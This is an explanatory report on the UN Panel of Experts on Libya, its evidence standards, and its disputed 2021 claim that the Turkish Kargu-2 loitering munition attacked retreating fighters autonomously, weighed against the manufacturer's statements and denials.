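# The UN Panel of Experts on Libya and its 2021 report on the Kargu-2 drone

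## What is the Panel of Experts on Libya, and how does it investigate?

The Panel of Experts on Libya is a group of independent investigators who report to the United Nations Security Council on breaches of the sanctions it has kept on Libya since 2011. In March 2021 the Panel published a 548-page final report on a year of heavy fighting there. The Panel wrote in two paragraphs that "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", a small Turkish attack drone, had gone after retreating fighters. The press later presented this as possibly the first time a machine had chosen and attacked people in war.

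The Panel's members trace shipments, write to governments, collect photographs and testimony, and publish what they think they can support. The Panel is not a court, and the reliability of each claim depends on the evidence for it, which varies a good deal within a single report.

### From the embargo to the Panel

In 2011, the UN Security Council adopted resolution 1970 in response to the Libyan government's violence against civilians. Paragraph 9 obliges every UN member state to prevent the direct or indirect supply, sale or transfer of arms to Libya. The *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021) explains that this arms embargo also covers ammunition, military vehicles, spare parts and mercenaries, and that it applies to arms leaving Libya too. The Council also froze the assets of certain people and organisations, banned some people from travelling, and set up a committee to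 oversee the sanctions.

Weeks later, the Council authorised a no-fly zone over Libya in resolution 1973 and created the Panel in paragraph 24 of the same resolution. It recalled this history when it last renewed the Panel, in a text published in the Dutch official gazette, Officiële Bekendmakingen. The Panel investigates and makes recommendations, but the Committee decides whether to put a person or company on the sanctions list. The Committee can be slow to decide. In 2021 the experts asked it to "expeditiously consider" names they had been submitting since 2018.

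The Panel exists only as long as the Security Council renews its mandate. Resolution 2509 (2020) governed the work behind the 2021 report. Resolution 2769 extended the mandate to 15 May 2026, according to the Libya Herald's *UN Security Council Resolution 2769 updates Libya sanctions regime* (2025). On 14 April 2026 the Council unanimously adopted resolution 2819, which extends the sanctions and the Panel until August 2027, according to *Security Council extends sanctions regime on Libya until August 2027* (2026) from UNSMIL, the UN's mission in Libya. Yeni Safak's *UN Security Council renews authorization for Libya oil smuggling inspections* gives the exact end date as 15 August.

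Six experts signed the 2021 report: Lipika Majumdar Roy Choudhury (the Panel's coordinator), Alia Aoun, Dina Badawy, Luis Antonio de Alburquerque Bacardit, Yassine Marjane and Adrian Wilkinson. Their cover letter doesn't give their specialisms, but the work called for several: they had to identify weapons from wreckage, follow ships and cargo aircraft, interview survivors of a massacre of migrants, and examine the accounts of Libya's sovereign wealth fund. They gave the report to the Committee on 18 February 2021. The Committee considered it on 5 March, and the Panel's letter passing it to the President of the Council is dated 8 March. The UN sets a word limit on such reports, so the main text is only 47 pages long and much of the evidence on weapons is in annexes, which the UN circulates without formal editing.

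The Panel cannot compel anyone to answer. The Council calls on states to supply information, and the experts can tell the Committee when a state doesn't. In 2021 they reported that Jordan, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates had sent either no response or no detail about arms shipments and supply chains. The liaison officer for the eastern side's main army answered none of their correspondence.

The experts cannot enter Libya at will. They managed a trip in late November 2020, during the pandemic. They had to postpone visits to Benghazi for the 2024 report, partly because the UN had cut their travel money. They applied for visas on 4 April 2025, heard nothing, applied again in August, and received the visas in October.

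### A war with foreign suppliers

The 2021 report covers the period from 25 October 2019 to 24 January 2021. The fighting had started on 4 April 2019, when armed groups allied with Khalifa Haftar, a commander based in eastern Libya, attacked Tripoli, the seat of the UN-recognised Government of National Accord. Foreign states armed both sides. Haftar's forces had support from the United Arab Emirates, Russia and Jordan, among others, and from an estimated 800 to 1,200 operatives of Wagner, a Russian private military company. Turkey backed the government forces. Syrian fighters served on both sides.

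By the end of 2019 the two sides had reached a stalemate around Tripoli. Turkey and the Tripoli government signed a security and military cooperation agreement on 27 November 2019, and Turkey then sent frigates, air defence systems and military advisers. Government forces then launched a counteroffensive, Operation Peace Storm. They retook the western coast in April 2020 and had pushed Haftar's forces away from Tripoli by early June. By July the front was in central Libya, around Sirte and Jufrah. The UN mission announced a ceasefire agreement on 23 October 2020.

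### What the Panel accepts as proof

The Panel wrote that it had maintained "the highest achievable standard of proof". According to annex 3, it aims for verified documents, concrete evidence and the experts' own on-site observations. When the experts cannot inspect something themselves, they look for several independent sources and give more weight to principal actors and first-hand witnesses. They do not count a social media post as evidence until other sources corroborate it. But they accept statements that officials make through official channels as fact unless contrary facts emerge.

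The Panel adopts its text only if five of its six members agree, and it must be unanimous to recommend anyone for the sanctions list. It normally lets those it accuses reply. It also relies on sources whose names it keeps in secure UN archives, so readers cannot check them.

For embargo breaches, annex 3 gives no standard of proof more exact than "highest achievable". For violations of humanitarian and human rights law, it gives two standards in consecutive sentences, first "reasonable grounds to believe" and then the far more demanding "beyond a reasonable doubt". The annex also states that the Panel was "prevented from visiting Libya", although the main text records the November trip. These may only be slips in an unedited annex, but they make the general standard a poor guide to how sure the experts were about a particular weapon.

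The wording of individual findings indicates how confident the Panel was in them. It called some conclusions "almost certain" and others "highly probable". It judged only "on a balance of probability" that SADAT, a Turkish military consultancy, was active in Libya, which the company denied.

### The case of the *Bana*

The Panel's case against the *Bana*, a Lebanese-flagged merchant ship, is among its best documented. The Panel investigated a ship only when it showed several of twelve warning signs for arms smuggling at once, and the *Bana* showed ten. The signs included frequent changes of owner, containers stacked along the edge of the deck to hide the rest of it, and a silent Automatic Identification System, the transponder that broadcasts a ship's position.

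The *Bana* left Mersin, in Turkey, on 24 January 2020, with Gabes in Tunisia as its declared destination. Its signal stopped on the morning of 27 January and returned on the evening of 29 January, by which time the ship was heading away from Libya. The signal was missing for more than 62 hours, though at its earlier average speed the ship needed just under 30 hours to travel from where the signal stopped to where it returned.

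A gap like that shows only that the ship had time to stop at a port. The experts identified the port from a fuel receipt dated 29 January, which showed that the *Bana* refuelled in Tripoli between 8:20 and 15:20. They also published a picture of a Turkish frigate escorting the ship off Tripoli.

The evidence about the cargo came through Italy, after the *Bana* sailed on to Genoa and the authorities there seized it and arrested the captain on 6 February. The Panel obtained the written testimony of three crew members. They described an unplanned stop in Mersin, where the ship took on tanks, trucks with rocket launchers and machine guns, and containers with "explosive" stickers. Ten Turkish soldiers came aboard. The crew members said that the transponder had been switched off repeatedly and on purpose, and that Libyan and Turkish military personnel had controlled the unloading in Tripoli. Photographs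 from the voyage show a Turkish Firtina howitzer and a Korkut anti-aircraft gun on board.

The case is strong because the fuel receipt is evidence even if the sailors lied, and the photographs are evidence with or without the transponder data. The Panel was also restrained in its conclusion, counting one violation, "possibly" three, even though the crew spoke of earlier arms runs and the ship had stopped transmitting in the same way near Misrata at the start of January.

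The Panel could not have built this case alone, because it needed a state to detain the ship and investigate the crew. When another vessel, the *Cirkin*, headed for Misrata in June 2020, three Turkish frigates kept European naval inspectors away, and the ship unloaded in a port closed to other traffic. The Turkish navy said the cargo was medical supplies. The Panel called this "totally unconvincing", but it had no crew testimony or photographs of the hold from that voyage to counter the claim.

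### Drones, and a "totally ineffective" embargo

An armed drone is a reusable unmanned aircraft that fires weapons and returns to base. The Panel calls it an "unmanned combat aerial vehicle". A loitering munition is a single-use flying weapon that can wait over an area before diving onto a target. An autonomous weapon, which diplomats call a lethal autonomous weapons system (LAWS), is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Autonomy depends on who or what picks the target, so a loitering munition may be autonomous or may have an operator who chooses every strike. The Panel's 2021 report spells out all three terms in its list of abbreviations but doesn't define them.

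At the end of 2019 Haftar's forces had air superiority over most of the country, with jets, attack helicopters and Emirati-supplied Wing Loong II armed drones. In February 2020 the Panel identified the transfer of at least nine Wing Loong IIs from a Libyan base to one in Egypt. The embargo also covers exports, so the Panel held the Emirates responsible for this breach as well as for supplying the drones.

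The government forces had Bayraktar TB2 armed drones from Turkey, which at first achieved modest results. The TB2s could carry out only local strikes and were exposed to attack on the ground at the airports of Tripoli and Misrata. In the air they were easy targets for the Pantsir S-1, an air defence system that the Emirates had supplied to Haftar. Turkey's new air defences changed this balance early in 2020. In April the Panel added a second Turkish armed drone, the Anka, to its list of transfers. It was more than 80 per cent confident, based on images of wreckage, and wrote in the main text that the Anka was "probably" in use.

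The Panel's tables list two other loitering munitions besides the Kargu-2, both from April 2020. The experts attributed the Israeli-made Harpy to the government forces but did not name a supplier. They could identify neither the supplier nor the user of the Warmate. They explicitly warned against inferring responsibility from the country of manufacture.

The Panel was similarly cautious about the deadliest drone strike in the report. On 4 January 2020, a missile hit cadets at the military academy in Tripoli. The government's health ministry counted 30 dead and 33 wounded. Other sources counted 26 dead, and a defence ministry inquiry gave the death toll as 32 but listed 26 names. Military engineers who examined the site concluded that a drone had fired a Blue Arrow 7, a Chinese-made laser-guided missile, and the Panel reproduced their findings.

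The Panel considered that the strike had "almost certainly" violated international humanitarian law, because nothing indicated that the cadets were taking part in hostilities or that the academy was serving as a base for any other military purpose. It did not name the attacker. The fragments indicated a type of weapon, and the report on them came from a party to the war. The Panel's finding did not connect the Chinese missile with the Chinese-made Wing Loong IIs on Haftar's side, though a reader may do so.

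The Panel called the embargo "totally ineffective" and the violations "extensive" and "blatant". It explained that the states arming the two sides controlled the whole supply chain, so outsiders had few chances to detect or stop a delivery. The Panel found breaches by Haftar's backers and by Turkey and Qatar on the government side. It also found one by the United States, which had flown a captured Pantsir out of Libya.

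The Panel can find a breach of the arms embargo even when the Tripoli government invited the help. States that operated in Libya with that government's approval could point to resolution 2214 (2015), in which the Security Council urged them to combat terrorism "by all means", but the Panel answered that the embargo took precedence. Turkey made a related argument, telling the Panel that it provided military training at the request of the official Libyan authorities under agreements between the two states. The Panel still classed the training as a breach.

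The Panel also treated every landing by a foreign military aircraft as a violation, whatever the aircraft carried. It confirmed 89 flights into Libya by Turkish military cargo planes between 21 May and 31 December 2020, but this figure is not a count of proven arms deliveries.

### The reports since 2021

Arms deliveries slowed after the ceasefire. Asharq Al-Awsat, in *UN: Fewer Libya Arms Embargo Breaches but Foreign Fighters Remain*, reported on a confidential paper in which the experts found fewer violations than in 2020 but again called the embargo "totally ineffective". In their 2022 report (S/2022/427), they again raised foreign military transport and training.

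None of the six people who signed the 2021 report signed the UN Panel of Experts on Libya's *Final report of the Panel of Experts established pursuant to resolution 1973* (2024). The new members narrowed the verdict slightly, finding the embargo ineffective "where Member States controlled the logistical flow" and the supply chains to armed groups. They also explained the difference between a "violation" and "non-compliance", which earlier readers had to infer. A violation is normally a physical transfer of arms, training or other support that no exemption covers. Non-compliance usually means failing to do something the Council requires, such as inspecting a suspect ship or answering the Panel.

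The Panel was still investigating drone shipments to both sides. On 31 March 2024 it identified a newly delivered Turkish Akinci armed drone at the Misrata airbase, next to a new hangar with room for about five. In June two container ships reached the Italian port of Gioia Tauro with concealed and falsely declared drone parts for Benghazi, in Haftar's territory. The Italian authorities identified them as components of a model called the FL-1. China replied that they came from a scrapped drone for disaster relief and were not military equipment. The Panel had asked to examine the parts and was still waiting for access when it finished the report.

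The Council's resolution 2769, adopted in January 2025, exempts military aircraft and naval vessels from the embargo if they enter Libya temporarily and solely to deliver permitted items or support permitted activities, the Libya Herald reported. The Panel's counts of violations from before and after the change are therefore not directly comparable.

The Panel's most recent report is its *Final report of the Panel of Experts* (2026), which the Committee received on 19 February and considered on 24 March. The Panel had reviewed its methods in light of new technologies, including artificial intelligence. It continued to use open sources as initial information and added further evidence to its existing checks, especially when establishing a violation. The Panel found Belarus, Egypt, Italy, Pakistan and Turkey in breach of the embargo, according to the barrister Maya Lester's summary, *UN Panel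 of Experts presents annual Libya sanctions report* (2026). One documented shipment took armoured vehicles from the Emirates to both Misrata and Benghazi, as reported in Il Foglio's *A UN report exposes the failures of Operation IRINI on arms trafficking* (2026).

The Panel says that states and Libyan armed groups now bypass the embargo openly by announcing their military cooperation. Commanders in the west and east, who were enemies in 2020, have had a mutually beneficial arrangement for evading it since 2022. In their summary, the experts also highlight dual-use goods, which are civilian products with military uses. These goods are weakly regulated, and armed groups can buy them through indirect channels. The experts describe them as force multipliers but do not name any drones among them.

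## What did the 2021 report say about the Kargu-2, and on what evidence?

The UN Panel of Experts on Libya mentioned the Kargu-2 in its 2021 report to make a point about the arms embargo. In paragraphs 60 to 65, headed "Impact on conflict dynamics", the Panel described how foreign deliveries had changed the war during 2020. It named nine Turkish-supplied systems there, from frigates to jamming equipment. It named the Kargu-2 once, in paragraph 63, and described in the next sentence how such weapons had been set up. It mentioned "lethal autonomous weapons systems" again in paragraph 64 and wrote nothing else about autonomy in the passage.

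### The campaign in six paragraphs

The Panel's account starts with the stalemate at the end of 2019. Haftar's forces controlled the routes into Tripoli, and the government held Tripoli and Misrata. Haftar's side generally failed to draw government units out into rural areas, where they would be easier to defeat. The experts thought that Haftar's success by then depended on a local war of attrition.

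Turkey dealt with the air threat first. Its frigates covered the western coast, Hawk missiles protected the airports of Tripoli and Misrata, and Korkut guns and shoulder-fired missiles guarded other important sites. Haftar's aircraft could no longer stop Turkey from bringing in equipment. Turkish advisers trained in NATO tactics helped the government forces plan in phases and react quickly, while Haftar's forces needed approval from the highest level for every military decision.

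Prime Minister Faiez Serraj announced Operation Peace Storm on 27 March 2020. The frigates and Korkut guns now formed a mobile air defence "bubble" around the advancing troops. Turkish signals intelligence and armed drones supplied information about the enemy, and Firtina howitzers and Sakarya rocket launchers fired precision munitions at mid-twentieth-century tanks and heavy artillery. In the report's account, the loitering munitions appear only after this, when Haftar's forces were already retreating. The Koral, a Turkish jamming system, disabled Haftar's drones.

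In the last two paragraphs, the experts wrote that Haftar's units were neither trained nor motivated to defend themselves against the new technology and usually retreated in disarray. The experts called Turkey's introduction of that technology "a decisive element" in the units' defeat in western Libya. A new stand-off followed once MiG-29 and Su-24 jets had arrived in May and Russian private military companies were operating Pantsir air defence systems.

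For this argument, the Panel needed to show that the weapons came from Turkey and that they worked. It didn't need to establish who or what had picked the targets, because a Kargu-2 under an operator's full control would also have breached the embargo. That is probably why the report's wording is so vague on that question, which later readers cared about most.

### "Hunted down and remotely engaged"

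In paragraph 63, the Panel wrote that supply convoys and retreating fighters were "hunted down and remotely engaged". This wording leaves unclear whether anyone was controlling the drones. Engaging a target remotely means attacking it from a distance, so the phrase fits a drone with an operator at least as well as one without. The Panel also listed the convoys first, and may have meant trucks as much as people.

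The Panel then named the weapons as armed drones "or" lethal autonomous systems, gave the Kargu-2 as an example with the words "such as", and ended the phrase with "other loitering munitions". Because of the "or", the sentence would still be true if armed drones had carried out all of these attacks. Stop Killer Robots' *Response to report of killer robots in Libya* left out the armed drones and the "or" when it quoted the sentence.

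The "or" supports only a limited conclusion, though, because in paragraph 64 the experts wrote that the retreating units suffered "continual harassment" from armed drones *and* lethal autonomous weapons systems. They evidently believed that both had been used.

It is harder to tell which weapons the Panel counted as autonomous. If "such as" covers the rest of the phrase, the category includes every loitering munition in the campaign, including the government forces' Harpy. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case by Rešlová in the Red Cross's online casebook, reprints an article by James Vincent of The Verge that explains how the Harpy works. The weapon dates from the 1980s, can circle for up to nine hours, and drops onto any air defence radar whose emissions it detects. A Harpy could therefore fit the Panel's description even if no software had recognised a person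 or a vehicle.

The phrase "other loitering munitions" could grammatically be a separate item in the list or another example of autonomous weapons. If it is a separate item, the Kargu-2 is the only autonomous weapon that the Panel named. The Panel called the Kargu-2 simply a "loitering munition" in its table of embargo breaches and in the title of annex 30.

### "Fire, forget and find"

In the next sentence, which concerns autonomy, the Panel wrote that the weapons were "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" between operator and munition. Data connectivity here means the radio link through which an operator sees the drone's video and sends it commands. The sentence describes how the weapons were programmed, and their operators may still have had a link and been using it. The Panel did not report an attack in which the link was off, and Vincent noted in The Verge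 that it remained unclear whether one had occurred.

A weapon can work without a data link to its operator and still not be autonomous. A missile that flies to coordinates typed in by a soldier needs no link after launch, but the soldier has chosen the target. The operator also chooses the target of what the military usually calls a "fire and forget" missile, which then homes in on it by itself.

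The Panel's extra word, "find", makes the claim stronger. If a weapon has to find its target after launch, nobody has picked that particular target beforehand, and the weapon is autonomous as diplomats use the term. The word is the best support in either paragraph for the reading that later spread in the press.

The experts qualified their description with "in effect" and wrote that the weapons had a "capability". But they also wrote that the weapons *were* programmed in this way, which is a claim about the munitions in Libya, not just about a mode the manufacturer offers. They didn't say how they knew this or who had done the programming, which could have been Libyan crews, Turkish advisers or someone from the company.

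The official French version of the report by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) makes the claim firmer. The translators dropped the word "capability" and wrote that the weapons were really "en mode d'autoguidage automatique" (in automatic self-guidance mode). But the French text is a poor guide to what the experts meant, because two paragraphs later the translators credited the Tripoli government with deploying the MiG-29 and Su-24 jets, which the Panel's own table lists as Russian transfers to Haftar's side.

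### Whose "significant casualties"?

The report mentions losses in connection with these weapons only in paragraph 64, and the passage is easy to misread. The Panel wrote that armed drones and lethal autonomous weapons systems were proving "a highly effective combination" against Haftar's Pantsir S-1 air defence systems. The next sentence begins "These suffered significant casualties, even when used in a passive electro-optical role".

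"These" refers to the Pantsirs, because only an air defence system can have a passive electro-optical role. In that role, the crew tracks aircraft with cameras and leaves the radar off, here to avoid jamming. "Casualties" is an odd word for vehicles, and crew members may well have died in them, but the Panel gave no figure for vehicles or crew lost.

In Aviation Week's *UN: Turkish Drones Attacked Libyan Forces In Autonomous Mode*, Steve Trimble (2021) read the sentence correctly. Vincent assigned the casualties to Haftar's forces as a whole, as did the French translators, who wrote that the forces had lost a great number of fighters. Even on that reading, the Kargu-2's share of the casualties would be unknown. Jack McDonald, a lecturer in war studies at King's College London, pointed out that casualties are hard to attribute to any one system because the fighting also involved long-range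 missiles and howitzers.

### No date, no place, no victim

The Panel did not describe any specific attack by a Kargu-2. It gave no date or location, no number of launches or hits, and no names or number of people killed or wounded. It did not identify the unit that used the drone. It also did not say how any target was chosen, which determines whether an attack is autonomous.

The Panel gave no date for the pursuit of the retreating forces, saying only that it happened "subsequently", after the breakout from Tripoli. The date usually given, March 2020, is when Operation Peace Storm was announced.

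The experts were far more specific when they had an incident to investigate. They recorded that explosions in Qasr Bin Ghashir at about 10 p.m. on 3 June 2020 killed 17 civilians, nine of them from one family, and injured 16 others in or near their homes. Pictures showed that the area had come under heavy attack, but the experts said the resolution was too low to identify the type or origin of the munitions. With the Kargu-2, they identified a weapon but no specific incident, and they did not mention the drone in their section on attacks with explosive weapons, where they assessed strikes under the laws of war.

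### Footnotes 43 and 47

The Panel attached its list of sources, footnote 43, to the heading above paragraph 60, so it covers all six paragraphs at once. The experts wrote that they had developed the passage from:

- confidential military sources
- reporting by UNSMIL
- a policy brief by Ioannis Sotirios Ioannou and Zenonas Tziarras for the PRIO Cyprus Centre, a research institute in Nicosia
- the Panel's own continuing analysis
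- an article by Jason Pack and Wolfgang Pusztai for the Middle East Institute, a think tank in Washington
- social media commentary

A reader cannot tell which of these supports the sentence about programming. A confidential source who had handled the drones would be much stronger evidence than a comment on social media. Both think-tank papers have "Turning the tide" in their titles, and the Panel wrote in paragraph 65 that remote air technology "turned the tide". The experts may have taken some of their framing from outside analysts, which is reasonable in a summary of a campaign but doesn't help establish how a particular munition operated.

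Trimble reported that a footnote attributed the Kargu-2 claim to a single confidential source. He seems to have meant footnote 47, which reads "Confidential source", but the Panel attached that note to the last sentence of paragraph 63, about the Koral jamming Haftar's drones. The two sentences on autonomous weapons have no footnote, only a reference to annex 30. The claim may therefore rest on one informant, on several, or on the experts' inference from what the manufacturer said the drone could do.

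### Table 4 and annex 30

The Panel was more definite that the Kargu-2 was in Libya at all. In table 4, which covers arms transfers to the government forces, the experts listed an "STM Kargu-2 loitering munition", named Turkey as responsible and gave 27 May 2020 as the date identified. They did not qualify this finding, whereas in the next row they called Turkey's responsibility for an Iranian-made missile, the Misagh-2, only "highly probable".

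The Kargu-2's row has no remark about sources either. The layout of the French table shows that a nearby remark about images of wreckage applies to the Anka armed drone.

The Panel identified the drone's transfer two months after the offensive began and nine days after Haftar's forces left the Watiyah airbase, one of their main losses in the west. The table's dates record when the Panel identified a transfer, which could be long after the delivery, so they do not show that the drone arrived too late for most of the fighting. The *Bana*, the cargo ship whose crew testified in Italy, unloaded its howitzer in Tripoli at the end of January, but the table gives 21 March. The experts identified the Sakarya rocket launcher only on 18 July, although they wrote that it had supported the breakout from Tripoli months earlier.

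Loitering munitions were in use before 27 May. Small Wars Journal's *Drone Losses Impact Turkey's Fighting in Libya* reports that both sides used them in the April fighting, and the Panel identified the Harpy on 6 April and the Warmate on 14 April. Reports of "kamikaze" drones from that month are therefore evidence of the Kargu-2 only if they name the model.

Annex 30 is a single page, titled "Infographic for STM Kargu-2 loitering munition". The Panel used such infographics to present the details and evidence of major embargo breaches. By comparison, the case against the *Bana* takes up six pages. A page of images can be enough to identify a drone by its shape or wreckage. But the same drone can fly with or without an operator choosing its target, and a photograph of the wreckage will not normally show whether an operator did.

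The experts wrote in paragraph 58 that the lack of detailed answers from Turkey and other states undermined their ability to give the Committee "fully documented conclusions". They also had little access to Haftar's men, who would have been the obvious witnesses to what had attacked them. The experts' first visit to eastern Libya since July 2015 was a trip to Benghazi in September 2021, after the report had come out.

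### What the Panel has written since

The UN issued two corrections to the report under its original title, *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021). The first, dated 27 April 2021, is five pages long, and the UN library's catalogue describes it only as "Corrects text". In the second, dated 18 May, the Panel replaced one row in a table of its correspondence to show that Italy had answered its letter. Both came before the press discovered the Kargu-2 passage at the end of May, so neither could have been a response to the coverage.

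The next full report was the natural place for one. *Final report of the Panel of Experts* (Aoun, de Ramon and colleagues, 2022) covered March 2021 to April 2022, which includes the whole first wave of publicity. Three of its six signatories, Alia Aoun, Yassine Marjane and Adrian Wilkinson, had also signed the 2021 report. The Panel was willing to reopen old cases. It added 26 arms transfers that earlier reports had missed, and named those responsible in two cases that it had listed as unidentified in 2021.

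Neither the summary nor the main text's section on arms transfers mentions the Kargu-2 or autonomous weapons. The summary does mention drones, but as cheap consumer electronics that armed groups were using for military purposes. Aoun and colleagues set out the individual transfers in more than forty annexes, so the omission is not a retraction. Still, they did not use the most prominent parts of their report to defend, explain or withdraw the best-known sentences the Panel had published.

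## Could the Kargu-2 attack without an operator, and did it?

The Panel did not explain how it knew that the drones in Libya were programmed to attack without a data link. Any test of the claim has to start with the weapon itself. Most of the public information about the drone comes from its manufacturer, which described it differently before and after the 2021 report.

### The drone

The Kargu-2 is a small four-rotor drone that one soldier can carry and fly into a target. Its manufacturer, STM, is state-owned, according to Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021). MilitaryLeak's *KARGU Autonomous Rotary Wing Attack Drone* (2018) reports that a Turkish government committee founded STM in 1991 to provide engineering and logistics support to the armed forces.

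When STM presented the Kargu-2 at an arms fair in 2017, the drone had a range of 5 km and could fly for only 10 minutes, according to Army Recognition's *Expodefensa 2017* (2017). For later versions, Watts and Bode (2023) list an endurance of 30 minutes and a range of 5 km, or 10 km with an extra antenna, in *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)*. STM's brochure *Tactical Mini UAV Systems*, apparently from August 2021, calls this kind of range the "communication range", meaning the distance over which an operator can control the drone. The drone can fly much farther on its battery, covering 36 km in 30 minutes at a cruising speed of 72 km/h.

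The operator uses a portable touchscreen and sees video from a daylight camera with 10x zoom or from an infrared camera. The drone attacks by diving at up to 150 km/h and exploding. STM's current brochure, *KARGU*, lists an anti-personnel warhead that weighs 1.4 kg and throws out 840 metal fragments, each 4 mm across. A newer armour-piercing warhead can penetrate 300 mm of steel. Unlike most loitering munitions, the Kargu can also break off an attack, return and fly again.

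The Turkish military ordered the original Kargu in 2017. STM tested the Kargu-2 in July 2018, and by June 2020 the military had ordered at least 500, according to Watts and Bode. In a press release that month, STM wrote that the drone's development had "benefited greatly from field use" but did not say where. Turkish forces had reportedly flown the drone along the Syrian border. In the 2021 brochure, STM wrote that the Kargu had proved itself in "domestic and international missions".

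The controversy didn't hurt sales. STM announced its first export in July 2021, to an unnamed customer, reportedly Azerbaijan. Army Recognition's *Turkish company STM exports first Kargu kamikaze drone equipped with new warhead* (2025) reports that more than ten countries were using the anti-personnel version by May 2025, and that one of them had just ordered the armour-piercing version. Yaylali's *STM secures first European export of Kargu and Alpagu loitering munitions* reports an export to an unnamed European NATO country, which will mount the drones on armoured vehicles.

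### What STM advertised before the report

STM's sales text from before the controversy is the best evidence that the Kargu-2 could pick targets. *KARGU Rotary Wing Attack Drone* (sUAS News, 2020) reproduced the text four months before the Panel's report. It described a drone with "both autonomous and manual modes" that worked against static or moving targets with "machine learning algorithms embedded on the platform". If the algorithms run on the drone, it doesn't need a radio link to recognise an object. James Vincent's Verge article, which Rešlová reprints, quotes another version of the text that gives "vehicle, person etc." as examples of targets.

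STM also advertised swarms of 20 drones. Its chief executive at the time, Murat Ikinci, said that the Kargu had face recognition, which would let it look for particular people. Watts and Bode write only that STM was "reportedly developing" such software. The later paper *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) cites Bode and Watts but omits this qualification, calling the Kargu-2 one of the foremost systems that can target people by face recognition without an operator.

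An "autonomous mode" may not include attacking without an operator. TurDef's *Western Media Targets STM's Kargu-2*, an article on a Turkish defence site, explains the mode as "Autonomous Navigation and Control Algorithms", meaning that the drone flies itself while a human decides on the target. But the article also says, citing STM, that the drone uses object classification "to select and engage targets".

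STM's promotional videos also leave it unclear whether the drone can attack without an operator. In one from April 2018, the drone is "fire-and-forget through entry of the target coordinates". Its detection software then identifies a parked pick-up truck, and the drone attacks it. In another, from August 2020, an operator selects the target and starts the attack, and the drone carries out only the dive.

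### What STM and the Turkish government said afterwards

STM did not respond when The New York Times asked for comment on the Panel's report. Its new chief executive, Ozgur Guleryuz, then gave an interview to Nikkei Asia, which EurAsian Times summarised. He said an operator has to press a button to attack and can cancel at any time before the strike, and that the company used autonomous technology for navigation and for "differentiating humans, animals, vehicles". In another statement from June 2021, which Watts and Bode quote, he said the drone was "not capable of launching fully autonomous attacks on targets".

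STM went further in its export announcement that July, writing that human operators had complete control of every mission, "limiting the platform's autonomy to navigational purposes only". Navigational autonomy would not include telling humans from animals, which Guleryuz had mentioned a few weeks before, and in the same announcement STM said the drone had a "target recognition system".

Ismail Demir, Turkey's defence procurement chief, also denied the Panel's claim. Guleryuz denied that the drone could attack autonomously, but Demir said, "Technologically, we can put this capability on the field," as quoted in TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*. He said that Turkey did not use the capability, that it never engages a target it has not identified with complete certainty, and that its armed forces have an unambiguous procedure for giving the final order. His argument covers only the Turkish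 armed forces. The Panel did not identify the crews in Libya, and if they were Libyan, Turkish procedure may not have bound them.

In these statements, neither man denied that the Kargu-2 had been in Libya.

In *Loitering munitions*, Bode and Watts (2023) compare STM's wording before and after the report and conclude that the Kargu-2 seems to have a "latent capability" to strike without human assessment of the target. They noted in their catalogue that newer advertising no longer mentioned machine learning or the two modes. On its current product page, *KARGU*, STM again advertises machine learning, promising swarms that use deep learning to detect, classify and track objects and that share "target prioritization" among themselves. STM still says there that the operator fully performs each strike. The 2026 brochure omits that statement and mentions a "man-in-the-loop" only in connection with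 an optional radio seeker.

The seeker is a sensor that homes in on radio transmissions. In its 2021 brochure, STM answered "Yes" to "Automatic Target Selection" in the seeker's specifications, a few pages after assuring readers that a human performs every Kargu strike. A Kargu that used the seeker to select targets automatically would work much like the Harpy. Nothing suggests that the drones in Libya had this seeker, but the brochure shows that we can infer little about a particular function from the general assurance.

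### Three ways to strike without a data link

A drone can attack without a data link in at least three ways, and in only one of them does it choose the target.

The Kargu-2 can fly to coordinates that the crew enters before launch and explode there. The Israeli Hero-30 accepts coordinates for stationary targets, and STM advertised the same feature for the Kargu in its 2018 video.

The Kargu-2 can lock on to a vehicle that the operator marks on the screen. Software then keeps the vehicle in view and steers the drone towards it. If the link to the operator fails after that, the drone can still finish the attack.

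It can also search an area and pick a target itself. The crew decides beforehand where it should search and for what kind of target. The Harpy finds its targets by their radar signals, which are fairly easy to tell apart. A Kargu-2 would have to recognize trucks and people in camera images.

A government crew might target a convoy of Haftar's trucks 5 km away, retreating along a coastal road at 40 km/h. With preset coordinates, the drone would need a little over four minutes to arrive, and the trucks would have moved almost 3 km by then. The crew could therefore hit the convoy only if it had stopped or if they had correctly guessed where it would be. If a bus were at those coordinates instead, the drone would hit it.

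With lock-on, the operator flies the drone to the road, sees the trucks and marks the third one. A jammer then cuts the link, and the drone follows that truck and dives. Nobody can call it back, but a person saw this particular truck and decided to attack it.

In a search, the crew gives the drone a stretch of road to search for trucks. After the flight out, it has about 26 minutes left, enough to cover about 30 km of road at cruising speed. With the 10-minute battery of 2017, it could have covered only 7 km. The drone attacks the first object that its software classifies as the right kind of truck. Nobody has seen that truck before the drone dives, and it may belong to a farmer. Zachary Kallenborn, who studies drone warfare at the University of Maryland, gave a similar example in The New York Times' *A.I. Drone May Have Acted on Its Own in Attacking Fighters* (2021), saying that software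 could mistake a farmer with a rake for a soldier with a gun.

In all three cases, an investigator who reached the road the next day could find the same burnt truck, small metal fragments, and pieces of rotor and camera. "The Kargu-2 used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually," Kallenborn told The Verge. The electronics might help if they survived the explosion, but even they won't always show what a weapon can do, according to *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, a commentary from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute.

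Theatrum Belli's *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye* objects that the Panel could hardly have established full autonomy without equipment to intercept the drones' radio signals. The objection is fair, but even intercepting the signals would not have settled the question. Radio silence is consistent with all three kinds of attack, and a drone that is still sending video may have chosen its own target while the operator watched.

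### What the Panel's words imply and what the denials rule out

The Panel's statement that the weapons were programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity" fits all three. "Fire" and "forget" don't narrow the possibilities much, since STM had used "fire-and-forget" for a drone that flies to coordinates. Only "find" suggests a search, and even that could mean something weaker. In the 2018 video, the drone flew to a position that somebody had entered and then found the truck there. If the Panel meant this function, a human had chosen the place and probably knew what was parked there.

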